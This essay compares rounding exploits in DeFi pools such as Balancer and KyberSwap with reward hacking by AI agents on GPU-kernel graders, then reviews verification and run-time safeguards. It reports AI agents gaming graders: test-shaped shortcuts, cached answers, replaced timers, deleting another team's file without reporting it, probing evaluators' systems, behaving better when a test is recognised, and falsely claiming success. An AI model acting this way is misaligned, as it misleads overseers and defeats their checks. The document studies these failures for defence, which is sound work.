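*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs on computers. An evolutionary program scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. It works only from the score and has no information about what its author intended.

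In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short step of simulated time. This worked well for ordinary movements, but the errors added up in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, gaining energy from these errors and swimming at unrealistic speeds.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Its energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

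1 + ω²h²,

where h is the length of the step and ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight with ω = 1 gains about 1% in a simulated second, while one with ω = 10 gains about 170%. Someone who tests the simulator on slow movements will hardly notice the error, but a search that rewards speed will favor the movements where the error is large.

Nick Cheney's team later evolved soft robots made of small cells, using a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have so few cells, and therefore such long steps, that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out with a force that made the robot vibrate and drift along. Selection had moved the robots into the state where the simulator was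 least accurate, much as Balancer's attacker moved a pool into the state where rounding mattered most. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

A third case resembles the overflow at Cetus. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, and the program produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once. These solutions applied forces so large that the stored number overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft and gave a perfect score.

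These anecdotes show that a search can exploit arithmetic errors without understanding arithmetic or knowing what anyone intended. They cannot show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. All three faults were probably easy to find, since many different twitches, small bodies or large forces would have triggered them. Random changes would have been very unlikely to produce the exact payment that KyberSwap's flaw required.

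### Fast code and loose tolerances

AI models now write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the computing in AI. In KernelBench, a widely used test, a model receives a program written with the PyTorch library and must write a faster kernel that computes the same thing. An automatic grader compares the two outputs and measures the speedup. The outputs of two correct programs can differ slightly because computers store fractions with limited precision, so the grader has to allow some tolerance. Someone has to decide which errors are too small to matter, as with the rounding in Balancer's code.

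Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that the grader's error tolerance was much too loose for some problems. With 16-bit numbers, the grader accepts any value within 0.01 of the correct one. On 4 of the 60 problems they examined, every correct value is smaller than 0.01, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes.

One of the four problems is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The test rows have 393,216 entries, so a typical share is about 0.0000025. One kernel split each row into 384 blocks and calculated the shares within each block. Its rows added up to 384 instead of 1, but each value was below 0.01, so the kernel passed. For two days, Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result. Another kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and received credit for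 a 283-fold speedup. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

The errors were tiny in absolute terms and enormous in relative terms, the same difference that let one lost unit reprice every share in a pool. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed a relative test,

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02,

where y is the correct output, ŷ is the kernel's output, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. An all-zero output scores exactly 1 and fails, and the kernel that worked in blocks would score about 383. They also check known properties of an operation, such as softmax rows adding up to 1, which do the same job as an AMM's invariant. Even so, the first draft of their own set of 12 problems nearly repeated the fault. The largest correct value in one problem was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance.

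Both faulty kernels were probably honest mistakes. They appeared with "no optimisation pressure", as Agarwal and colleagues put it, meaning that nobody was training a model to raise its score. Working in blocks is a natural way to write a fast kernel, and it is easy to forget to combine the blocks. But skipping work saves time, so a developer who keeps the fastest kernel that passes will tend to keep such mistakes. If the developer also uses the score as a reward in training, the model will learn to repeat them.

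*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel written by GPT-5.5 that looks much less like an accident. The kernel was meant to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so returning them unchanged gave the right answer. The kernel did this only if the input had the same dimensions as the test input, and otherwise performed the real calculation. It received credit for a 374-fold speedup.

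Zhang and colleagues gave seven leading models five attempts at each problem. They then also tested the kernels on hidden inputs, made by tripling the original numbers, dividing them by 100 or reversing their signs. The extra tests affected about 14% of the problems, though some of the kernels that failed had unstable formulas rather than shortcuts. Two AI reviewers agreed on flagging six of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and a manual check confirmed four of them as exploits. Zhang and colleagues removed these by generating new kernels without showing the models the test inputs.

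The two groups' repairs close different gaps. The ReLU shortcut gives exactly the right answer on positive inputs, so a relative error test would not catch it. Zhang and colleagues kept a fixed tolerance of 0.001 for 32-bit numbers, so an all-zero answer to the softmax problem would probably still pass. KyberSwap's first repair similarly stopped the reported attack but left a related one open.

### Faults in the grader

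Some exploits target how a grader runs the code rather than the grader's error tolerance. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA used AI agents to speed up 235 kernels taken from real AI models. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming by AI systems that work for a score (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026, *SOL-ExecBench*). Some submissions calculated the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a saved copy during the timed run. Others replaced the function that measured the time.

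Some agents also did a 32-bit calculation in 16 bits and converted the result back. Lin and colleagues allow this if the input and output have the same format and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. The specification therefore determines whether lower precision is an optimization or an exploit.

To set the tolerances, they ran the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, measured how much tolerance it needed, and added a 25% margin. They also calculated the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work, and flagged any faster result for investigation. This check can reveal an exploit that nobody anticipated. Agarwal and colleagues caught their 283-fold speedup by the same reasoning.

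*Kevin* (2025) describes a fault in the KernelBench grader, which ran the reference program first and then gave the new kernel the same memory for its output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the reference program had left the rest there. The developers corrected such faults before using KernelBench to train the Kevin model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

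*Kernel Contracts* (2026) recounts a similar case at Sakana AI, where AI-written kernels achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times. It treats the case as a specification gap, because the kernels were claimed to work for every input size in a class but the test covered only a few. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) proposes a broader fix. It installs each kernel in the software that runs a complete AI model and measures the model's accuracy, so a numerical error counts if it harms the result. This test is closer to what users want, but a rare error could still go unnoticed if the accuracy tests never trigger it.

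### Current rates of reward hacking

Published rates vary widely, partly because the tests differ. *SpecBench* (2026) reports high rates on kernel tasks in all three models it compares, with an average of 78.5%, compared with 44.1% on a set of optimization contests. The gap between the measured score and real performance also grew as the models took more steps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found much lower rates on different tasks, in which models work with tools.

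The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models that had to hack simulated computer systems, within set rules, to find hidden strings. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks the task's rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, although no prompt had suggested it. An AI monitor reviewed the runs, and AISI treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives the number of runs as 475 per model.

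The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards. The tracker covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it.

The table combines these results. The AISI figure comes from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Gray Swan's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

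| Test | Task | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| *SpecBench* | Writing fast kernels | GPT-5.1-Codex 70.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 84.0% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Tasks with tools | Claude Opus 4.5 0%, DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9% |
| AISI | Hacking within rules | GPT-5.4 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary agent tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest rate in one row and the lowest in the next. The rate therefore depends on the task and the definition of cheating, not only on the model.

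Capability does not explain the differences well either. AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that training methods matter more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's (2026) survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, but concluded that they hack in more sophisticated ways. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

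A low cheating rate can also mean that a model recognizes the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Across the full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest, in about 30%. But on a programming task with a weak grader, Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit the grader about as much as Opus 5.5 did. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If the result holds up, tests like these may understate how often the newest models cheat in real use.

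### What AMMs and AI training have in common

The best reason to expect AMM thefts to be informative about AI is that both involve a search under similar conditions. An attacker can try a trade on a private copy of the blockchain and see the exact profit. A kernel grader likewise shows almost at once whether the code passed and how fast it ran. Failed attempts use few resources in both cases, so the search can continue until something works.

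Intent also makes no difference to either the pool or the grader. A pool pays anyone whose trade passes its checks, and a grader credits any output within its tolerance. The designers of both had dismissed the states that caused trouble, such as a nearly empty pool or an output in which every number is tiny.

These conditions hold for some kinds of AI training but not all. If people rate a model's answers, feedback is slow and inconsistent, and a rater may notice that an answer is absurd. The comparison works best for code, mathematics and other tasks that a program can grade.

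Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model has already tried, so the model would almost never learn an exploit as exact as KyberSwap's from random attempts. But an AI agent that can write programs could calculate the payment from the contract's formula.

### Four differences

The AMM attackers knew what the designers intended. Balancer's attacker could read the developers' comment about rounding, and 100proof knew which faulty state to look for at KyberSwap. A training process lacks this knowledge and might miss subtle gaps. Sims's swimmers and Feldt's controller show that a search can exploit a fault without it, at least when the fault is easy to trigger. Language models can often infer what a task's designer wants, and in this respect current AI agents are closer to human attackers than to evolved swimmers. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action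 would be cheating and then took it.

The attackers' goals were also different. They wanted the money itself, whereas reward hacking depends on a difference between what developers reward and what those developers want. The best reply is that an AMM pool's checks are also a proxy for what its developers want, and the pool pays out on any trade that passes them, whatever the trader's motive.

That reply explains why a search finds the gap, but not what a model will aim for after training. Honest work also earns rewards, so training could produce a model that just does the work. In an experiment Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained the model o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then tested it on conflicts between human instructions and the grader. o3 strongly favored the grader, and did so more as its original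 training progressed. This is direct evidence that a model can come to aim for the score, but it comes from one model, which newer ones have since replaced.

Probably the strongest objection to comparing attackers with AI agents is that an attacker owes the pool nothing, whereas an agent works for the person who gave it the task. Developers train their models to follow instructions, but nobody trained Balancer's attacker to protect liquidity providers. However, models have cheated even when told not to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the scoring code or gained access to the stored answers. In a table from that report, which Rogero reprints, the cheating rate was 80% with both the original prompt and "Please do not cheat." It was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer likely intended, and 70% with "Please do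 not reward hack." All these figures are multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per prompt, and the differences between prompts may mean little.

Newer results give the objection more weight. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% suggests that a developer can produce an agent that rarely cheats, at least in tests, whereas an outsider has no comparable reason to hold back. But an agent inside a system has options that an outsider lacks. Some of NVIDIA's agents replaced the clock, while Balancer's attacker had to use the contract as it stood.

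The AMM record leaves out unsuccessful searches, so it cannot show how likely a search is to succeed. Laboratory researchers count every attempt, so their tests can measure a success rate. GPT-5.4's rate of 14.1%, for instance, corresponds to about 67 of 475 runs. But a hack that passes every check is counted as honest work, as the faulty softmax kernel was for two days. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that encourage cheating, so their rates may be higher than those in everyday use.

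### Three separate claims

People who compare AMM thefts with AI systems may be making any of three claims: that carefully reviewed systems contain gaps between intention and code, that a strong search finds these gaps, or that trained AI systems will look for them without being asked. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others.

| Evidence | Gaps exist | Strong search finds them | Trained systems seek them unprompted |
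|---|---|---|---|
| AMM thefts | Yes, even after several audits | Yes, but the number of failed searches is unknown | No evidence |
| Simulated evolution | Yes | Yes, for faults that are easy to trigger | No evidence, because selection acted only on the score |
| AI agents told to attack contracts | Yes | Yes for overflow, little so far for rounding | No evidence, because researchers asked for attacks |
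| Faulty softmax kernels | Yes | Little, because they were probably accidents | No evidence |
| GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel | Yes | Yes, in a single prompt | Some, because the prompt asked only for a faster kernel |
| Tests by AISI and Gray Swan | Yes, in rules and tasks | Yes, in some runs | Direct evidence |

The AMM thefts are excellent evidence for the first claim and good evidence for the second. They provide almost no evidence for the third, because the searchers were people who had decided to steal. That is why the replies to the objections about goals and loyalty relied on tests of AI models.

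Those tests support the third claim most strongly when the model is stuck. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain an answer instead of working it out. When a configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Rogero notes that some models behave well on standard tasks but start to hack on harder versions.

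There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce examined real conversations with coding agents for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the conversations contained a severe case. This does not prove that the agents set out to find a gap, because an agent can overstate its success without looking for one.

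There is much less evidence that models seek out numerical errors in particular. Most of the unprompted cheating in these tests involved leaked answers, altered tests or forbidden systems, which a model can find by looking around its environment. The ReLU shortcut and the kernels with reduced precision most resemble the AMM failures, but both were simple ways to skip work. Balancer's attacker had to amplify an error of less than one unit through dozens of tuned trades, and none of these tests recorded a model doing anything similar without being asked to find an exploit.

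## Which verification practices close the gap

Anyone who finds a rounding error in a pool can exploit it, so developers and auditors try to find it first. Balancer has an unusually detailed public record of how well they do. Several firms reviewed its code using different methods, but the theft of November 2025 exposed an error that had remained after all their reviews.

### What Certora proved in 2022

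Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) describes three months of work on three contracts, including the composable stable pool that the attacker emptied three years later. Certora used its Prover, a formal verification program that checks a contract against a list of rules by looking for any input that breaks one. Balancer and Certora wrote the rules together, and two researchers also read the code by hand. The Prover found some bugs and eventually showed that the code was "correct with respect to the formal rules".

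Certora has since named two of these rules, both about solvency:

- The pool shares that users hold never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

These rules prevent shares from being created out of nothing, but they don't limit what a trader can gain by swapping one token for another. If the toy pool of 1,000 A and 1,000 B has 1,000 shares and rounds payouts up, a trader can pay 10 A for 10 B, then trade the 10 B back for 11 A. The pool now has 999 A and 1,000 B, and the same liquidity providers still own all 1,000 shares. Both rules still hold, but the liquidity providers have lost 1 A.

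Buying cheap shares could also satisfy a solvency rule. In the simplified version of the Balancer attack, the trader bought 990 shares for 99 tokens, so the pool's assets increased. A rule catches this only if it specifies how much they should increase.

Certora also simplified the mathematics. The StableSwap calculation repeatedly multiplies and divides large unknown integers, which is very hard for a prover. A common solution is to replace such a function with a stand-in that keeps only some of its properties, for example that a larger payment buys more. Certora now says that abstracting the stable-math functions simplified the proofs but could hide small rounding errors that build up.

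The faulty rounding was in the scaling step, outside those functions. A simplified model could therefore include the rounding error and still miss the damage, because the lost fraction became expensive only under the real pricing formula in a nearly empty pool. Even with the right rule added, the 2022 proof might still have needed a more faithful model of the pricing.

### Two rules from after the theft

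After the theft, Certora named two further rules, the round-trip property and the requirement that no user operation lower the value of a pool share.

Both rules flag the toy pool that rounds up. The round-trip property fails on the second trade, when the trader gets back 11 A after putting in 10. The other rule detects the error on the first trade. It uses the value of a share, which is the square root of the product of the reserves, divided by the number of shares. This value starts at 1, and the first trade lowers it to 0.99995 if the pool rounds up or raises it to about 1.00045 if the pool rounds down. This rule also covers deposits and withdrawals, which the round-trip property does not.

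However, somebody has to decide how to calculate the value of a share, and a calculation that rounds can hide a loss. The whole-coin StableSwap code from the first section left D at 2,000 when the exact value was about 1,999.9995. A check that relied on this code would have missed the loss.

Neither rule protects a depositor from other shareholders. In the earlier example, a user deposits 1,999 tokens and receives only one share. Both rules still hold, because the value of a share rises and nobody swaps anything. Catching this requires another rule, such as that a user who deposits and immediately withdraws loses at most a tiny amount.

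Whether the round-trip property holds can also depend on how long the trader waits. *Balancer: ReCLAMM*, a report by the security firm Cantina, examines a V3 pool type that moves its own price range when the market price leaves it. An immediate round trip lost money. But a trader who pushed the price out of range, waited for the range to move and then traded back could profit if nobody else traded in the meantime. The project's fuzz tests had checked how the pool updated after one swap, but not whether a trader could profit by waiting and swapping back.

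Cantina rated the problem low severity, with high impact and low likelihood, and lists it as fixed. The problem came from the pool's design rather than its rounding, but it is still good evidence for the round-trip property, because a reviewer used that property to find a way to take money from liquidity providers before any reported theft.

### The right direction for each operation

Trail of Bits recommends working out the correct rounding direction for every arithmetic operation. In 2023 it released *roundme*, an "experimental human-assisted rounding analyzer", under Crytic, the name it uses for its blockchain tools. The user enters a formula and says whether the final result should round up or down, and the tool recommends a direction for each step.

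The reasoning is easy to follow by hand. Suppose a trader wants an amount b of a token whose reserve is x, and pays with a token whose reserve is y. Under the constant product formula without fees, the payment is

y·b / (x − b).

The pool must not charge too little, so the code should round b and y up and x down, since each of these raises the payment. The comment in Balancer V2's code gave the same directions for the two reserves, but the code rounded everything down.

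The next table applies three rules to a pool with 7 A and 2,000 B. Each A has an exchange rate of 1.5, so the reserve of A counts as 10.5. All three rules round the final payment up.

| Rounding after scaling | Price of 2 A (exactly 800 B) | Price of 3 A (exactly 1,500 B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve and request both down | 858 | 1,334 |
| Reserve and request both up | 750 | 1,667 |
| Reserve down, request up | 858 | 2,000 |

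Rounding both numbers down, as Balancer V2 did, undercharges for 3 A. Rounding both up corrects that price but undercharges for 2 A. Only the last rule is safe for both trades, but it overcharges the buyer of 3 A by a third in a pool this small.

This kind of analysis would probably have flagged Balancer's scaling step, since the developers had reached the right answer in their comment. It would have been less useful for Bunni, where each rounding direction was safe for a single operation. It is also hard to apply to an iterative solver, whose error depends on the starting guess and on when the code stops.

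Trail of Bits advises developers to write down their rounding rules during design, including rules for combined operations, with an informal proof of each, and then use those rules to decide what to test.

### Fuzzing and mutation testing

A tester using a fuzzer such as Echidna or Medusa, both made by Trail of Bits, writes a property as code, and the fuzzer generates sequences of calls that might break it. Trail of Bits tested Balancer V2 with Echidna in April 2021, before the scaling override existed, so those tests could not have caught the later flaw.

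Trail of Bits says many projects write fuzz tests and then stop maintaining them. A later code change can reverse the direction in which an existing function should round, as the override did at Balancer. The firm therefore recommends revisiting the tests after every code change and after every new kind of theft elsewhere, since attackers often reuse a flaw.

How a fuzzer chooses numbers matters as much as how long it runs. Suppose a pool charges a 0.3% fee and rounds payouts up, so that rounding can outweigh the fee only on payouts below about 333 units. A fuzzer that picks payout amounts evenly between 1 and 10¹⁸ would land below 333 about once in 3 quadrillion tries. If it first picked the number of digits at random and then a number of that length, it would land there about once in eight tries. The tester can also start the pool nearly empty, but has to suspect that this state is dangerous.

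Trail of Bits argues in *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) that fuzzing gives similar results to formal verification with much less skill and time. The firm was introducing a service that writes properties for fuzzing, so it had a commercial reason to say so. Chen, whose firm also does audits, calls this style of testing "overhyped" but well suited to rounding. A tester can apply a change and check the result without having to predict every effect.

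The argument from cost is convincing for errors that many inputs trigger, but weaker for KyberSwap's error, which depended on one exact payment. A prover has the opposite limitation, because it covers every input but often has to work on simplified code. Balancer's error was hard for both methods to catch because it caused serious losses only with the real formula and in an unusual state.

Mutation testing checks whether the tests catch mistakes. A program introduces a small deliberate mistake into the contract, such as a reversed rounding direction, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they don't check the rounding direction. In the toy pool, the mistake changes the payout for 10 A from 9 B to 10 B. Mutation testing would expose a test that accepts any payout within one unit of the exact 9.901 B, because that test would pass both versions.

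Code coverage is a weak check because it only measures how much of the code runs during testing. Trail of Bits recommends 100% coverage, but Balancer's faulty multiplication ran whenever a pool scaled an amount, so even a basic swap test would have covered it. The firm suggests finding such blind spots with slither-mutate, which alters the contract, and necessist, which removes lines from the tests. It does not cite a rounding error that either tool has found, so the case for using them here rests on reasoning alone.

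### What the Prover could handle in V3

Certora reviewed Balancer's third version before launch. According to Certora's *Balancer V3* (2024), Balancer was still making significant changes, and the two companies agreed that the review would follow the latest code instead of one fixed version. This kept the review relevant, but a proof applies only to the version that Certora's Prover analyzed, and any later change can invalidate it.

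The V3 vault was too complex for a complete proof, so Certora proved the round-trip property for a simplified pool and wrote tests for calculations that its Prover could not handle. The proof covered all possible values in that model, including tiny reserves. Certora says this makes such exploits "highly unlikely".

That seems somewhat strong, given what simplification concealed in 2022. An error can go undetected if it depends on a detail the model leaves out and on a state the tests never reach. Trail of Bits suggests concentrating fuzzing on the parts that a formal model simplifies, which would reduce this risk but not remove it. The problem isn't unique to Balancer. In *Scaling Formal Verification Across DeFi Ecosystems*, an abstract about work at Certora, Georgiev calls applying these techniques across different blockchains a continuing challenge.

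### What Balancer changed in the design

V3 also made the code easier to check. In V2, each type of pool did its own scaling and rounding for deposits and withdrawals. Balancer's *Rounding* explains that the V3 vault now does this work, and the pool calculates only the invariant and the token balance needed to reach a given invariant.

The vault sets the direction in which the pool rounds the invariant, because only the vault has the information about whether someone is depositing or withdrawing. The balance calculation always rounds up. Amounts that users receive round down, and amounts they pay round up. A reviewer can therefore check most of the rules in one place instead of comparing many pool contracts.

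But outside developers can still write their own pools, and the documentation warns that a pool that rounds either calculation the wrong way "could leak value". As with the comment in V2, safety depends partly on developers reading and following a written instruction.

V3 also performs all pool calculations with 18 decimal places. This helps with tokens that have fewer decimals, but it would not have prevented the 2025 theft by itself. OpenZeppelin's example involves 17 of the smallest units of a token that already had 18 decimals, and the code still lost 5.5% of their value.

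Removing composable pools had a more direct effect. V3 pools no longer trade their own shares, so a trader can't empty a pool by swapping borrowed shares for its reserves. V3 replaced composable pools with buffers, which hold a token and its interest-earning version and convert one into the other.

The buffers brought new risks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) lists 21 issues from a six-week review, three of them high severity. All three could have let someone drain the vault, and two were in the buffers. None was a rounding error. In one buffer flaw, the code failed to reset a spending permission, and the other let someone change which token a buffer held. Simplifying the pools moved some of the risk to the buffers, where the round-trip rule for swaps would not have detected it.

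### Limits that the contract enforces

A run-time check can stop an attack even if nobody foresaw its exact form. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* describes V3's limits as protection against "unknown unknowns". For example, V3 rejects the very small trades that attackers use to exploit rounding, because such trades have no legitimate use.

After the theft, Balancer introduced minimum token balances in weighted pools, a maximum imbalance in stable pools, and more cautious rounding. It made these changes even though Certora had reassessed many of the V3 contracts and found no vulnerabilities, according to The Cryptonomist's *How Balancer V3 turns a critical exploit into a new standard* (2026), an article written with AI assistance.

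| Limit in V3 | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum trade of 1,000,000 units after scaling | Trades in which one lost unit is a large share | Almost none |
| Minimum conversion of 10,000 units in a buffer | The same kind of trade in a buffer | Excludes conversions of less than about $10 of bitcoin, at $100,000 a coin |
| Minimum number of pool shares | Emptying a pool completely | The first depositor gives up a tiny amount |
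| Minimum trading fee | Profits from any remaining rounding error | Every trader pays at least the minimum |
| Stable pool reserves no further apart than 10,000 to 1 | Pricing against an almost empty reserve | Could block some trades after one token collapses |

The minimum trade keeps the relative error small, since losing one unit from a trade of at least 1,000,000 units changes it by at most 0.0001%. But the error can still matter if it affects a reserve, as it did in the earlier pool with 10 units of one token and 1,000,000 of the other. The new imbalance limit would forbid that pool because the ratio of its reserves is 100,000 to 1.

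A minimum number of shares cannot replace a minimum balance for each token, because a pool can have plenty of shares while one of its reserves is almost gone. Balancer's documentation calls the share limit a "more general and principled" alternative to the minimum balances in V1, but Balancer brought minimum balances back for weighted pools, possibly for this reason.

The timing of a check can matter more than its threshold. Balancer V1 enforced a minimum only at setup, which its documentation had warned users about, and that minimum failed in August 2026. V3 checks its minimum share supply on every withdrawal.

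V3 also limits how much a single deposit or withdrawal can change the invariant. In a stable pool, one operation cannot reduce it below 60% of its previous value or raise it above 500%. V2's stable pools had no such limit. But a cap per operation is useful only with a fixed minimum, because 20 withdrawals that each removed half of a pool would still shrink it to about a millionth of its original size.

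Balancer has blocked another way to reach extreme states. V3 lets traders borrow tokens from the vault during a transaction. The only limit was previously the largest number the contract could store, so a trader could run calculations with more tokens than existed. The Cryptonomist reports that the new pools reject such amounts.

### Pauses and rate limits

A pause can protect pools an attacker hasn't reached yet. Balancer V2's vault had a three-month pause window because its developers believed any serious flaw would appear by then. Balancer's documentation now calls that belief "hopelessly naive in retrospect". V3's window is four years, and a pause in force when it closes can last up to six more months while developers work on a repair.

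A power to pause that lasted four years would have covered most of the time that V2's error went unused, but perhaps not all of it. Balancer avoids making this power permanent because whoever controls the project in the future might abuse it. V3 reduces this danger by letting users withdraw their share of the reserves even during a pause. In V2, pausing the vault without turning on this emergency withdrawal would have locked in users' money.

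A fast pause also requires trusting someone to act without a vote. Balancer gives this power to an emergency group and delegates it to Hypernative, a monitoring company, according to its V3 security summary. New code also requires new permissions. Balancer put its stricter limits into new factories, the contracts that create pools, and token holders approved permissions for them in February 2026, as Balancer's *[BIP-910] Grant Permissions for New V3 Stable Pool and Weighted Pool Factories* (2026) records. Pools from the old factories don't automatically gain the new limits.

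The November 2025 attack showed the limits of even a fast pause. No person can react within a single transaction, so a pause usually comes too late to protect the first pool an attacker chooses.

Trail of Bits also recommends rate limits and time locks, which restrict how quickly money can move or settings can change. In V3, for example, the amplification coefficient can at most double or halve in a day. A limit on withdrawals would cap losses even from errors nobody has thought to test for. But it would also trap honest users. Depositors had good reason to pull large sums out of Balancer after the theft, and a strict limit would have stopped many of them from leaving.

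Chen suggests a different safeguard for services that account in shares, storing the share price separately and changing it only when interest accrues. Depositing or redeeming tokens then can't inflate the price. But a stored price can become outdated, as stored figures did at KyberSwap and yETH. This safeguard also suits lending services better than AMMs, whose shares have to reflect the outcome of every trade.

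### How strong the evidence is

Balancer V3 did not have the rounding error that emptied the V2 pools. Certora checked this during the attack, and Trail of Bits confirmed it independently. This is good evidence that the redesign removed the flaw, but much weaker evidence about any single practice, because Balancer had changed the rounding, the structure and the limits at the same time.

V3's later record is clean but short. Harrison (2026), in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*, mistakenly attributes the November 2025 theft to V3, when the attacker targeted V2. Harrison mentions only one later theft from Balancer, which was from the old V1 pools, and Balancer stated that its other products were unaffected.

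By mid-September 2026, Balancer's pools held only $58 million in total, down from a peak of more than $3 billion in 2021, so attackers had less reason to study V3. Balancer Labs' chief executive, Marcus Hardt, had also proposed closing the protocol and allowing only withdrawals from 30 October. If that happened, V3 would have had less than two years of ordinary trading, about half as long as V2's error went unexploited.

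Formal specification would have caught the Balancer flaw only if the specification contained the right property and the model kept the relevant arithmetic. Certora wrote a formal specification for these pools in 2022, and it didn't catch the flaw. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, is therefore too broad in claiming that this was a kind of bug that "formal specification would have caught by definition".

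Certora claims more specifically that its two later rules would have caught this class of error. This is correct in principle, as the toy pool illustrates, but the Prover would also have had to handle the real pricing code. Certora does not report in its account that it ran either rule on the old contracts. Such a test would be more persuasive than the argument, especially if it also counted the rules' false alarms.

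Security firms had recommended checking for rounding errors before November 2025. Trail of Bits recommended fuzz tests of Balancer's rounding in 2021, and in April 2025 Certora promoted formal verification as a way to find hidden rounding errors. It was apparently harder to apply what reviewers had learned to old contracts that still held money. Developers can check old code against new rules, but they have to pay for another review and may be unable to fix what it finds.

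Some evidence also comes from errors found before a theft. Certora (2026) reports that in 2025 it found customers' rounding errors that could lower the value of a share, and ten bugs of various kinds in live systems. This is better evidence than a rule chosen after the fact, but it comes from the firm that sells the service. Cantina's round-trip finding is easier to assess because its report describes the test and the conditions under which the trade was profitable.

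The evidence most strongly supports explicit rounding rules and run-time limits for large pools. They require few resources and work even if an auditor can't tell whether an error is profitable. Fuzzing and proofs are valuable for checking those rules, but readers need to know which properties were covered and what the model left out to interpret the results.

### AI auditing and patching

AI agents could make these reviews cheaper, and developers increasingly need them. Harrison reports that the blockchain project Harmony announced its closure in September 2026, citing threats from "state actors and AI agents". But cheaper reviews help defenders only if they find the relevant errors, and in the tests described earlier, none of 26 agent configurations found Abracadabra's rounding error. An AI audit that finds no rounding problems is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

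Agents may be more useful when another program can check their work. For example, an agent could propose a round-trip test, and a fuzzer could run it thousands of times. If the fuzzer finds a profitable trade, nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning, but if it finds nothing, a person still has to check that the test measures the right quantity.

Patching raises a similar difficulty. Trail of Bits has criticized a benchmark by the password-manager company 1Password for misrepresenting AI patching. In response, Trail of Bits published data on fixes that people and agents made in its own work, and released two agent "skills" (packaged instructions) for testing and reviewing security fixes. Reviewing fixes makes sense for arithmetic, where a convincing fix can create another error.

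Suppose an agent learns that buyers pay too little for 3 A in the pool with 7 A and 2,000 B, and makes the code round both scaled numbers up. The reported attack stops working and ordinary customers can still trade, so the patch would pass the two checks that CyberChainBench uses. But a buyer can now get 2 A for 750 B when the exact price is 800.

Human developers make the same kind of mistake, as KyberSwap's first repair showed. Tests of a patch must therefore check the general property, such as that share value never falls, as well as the attack that prompted the patch. The reviewer should also try nearby amounts and nearly empty pools, because the original attack covers only one path through the code.
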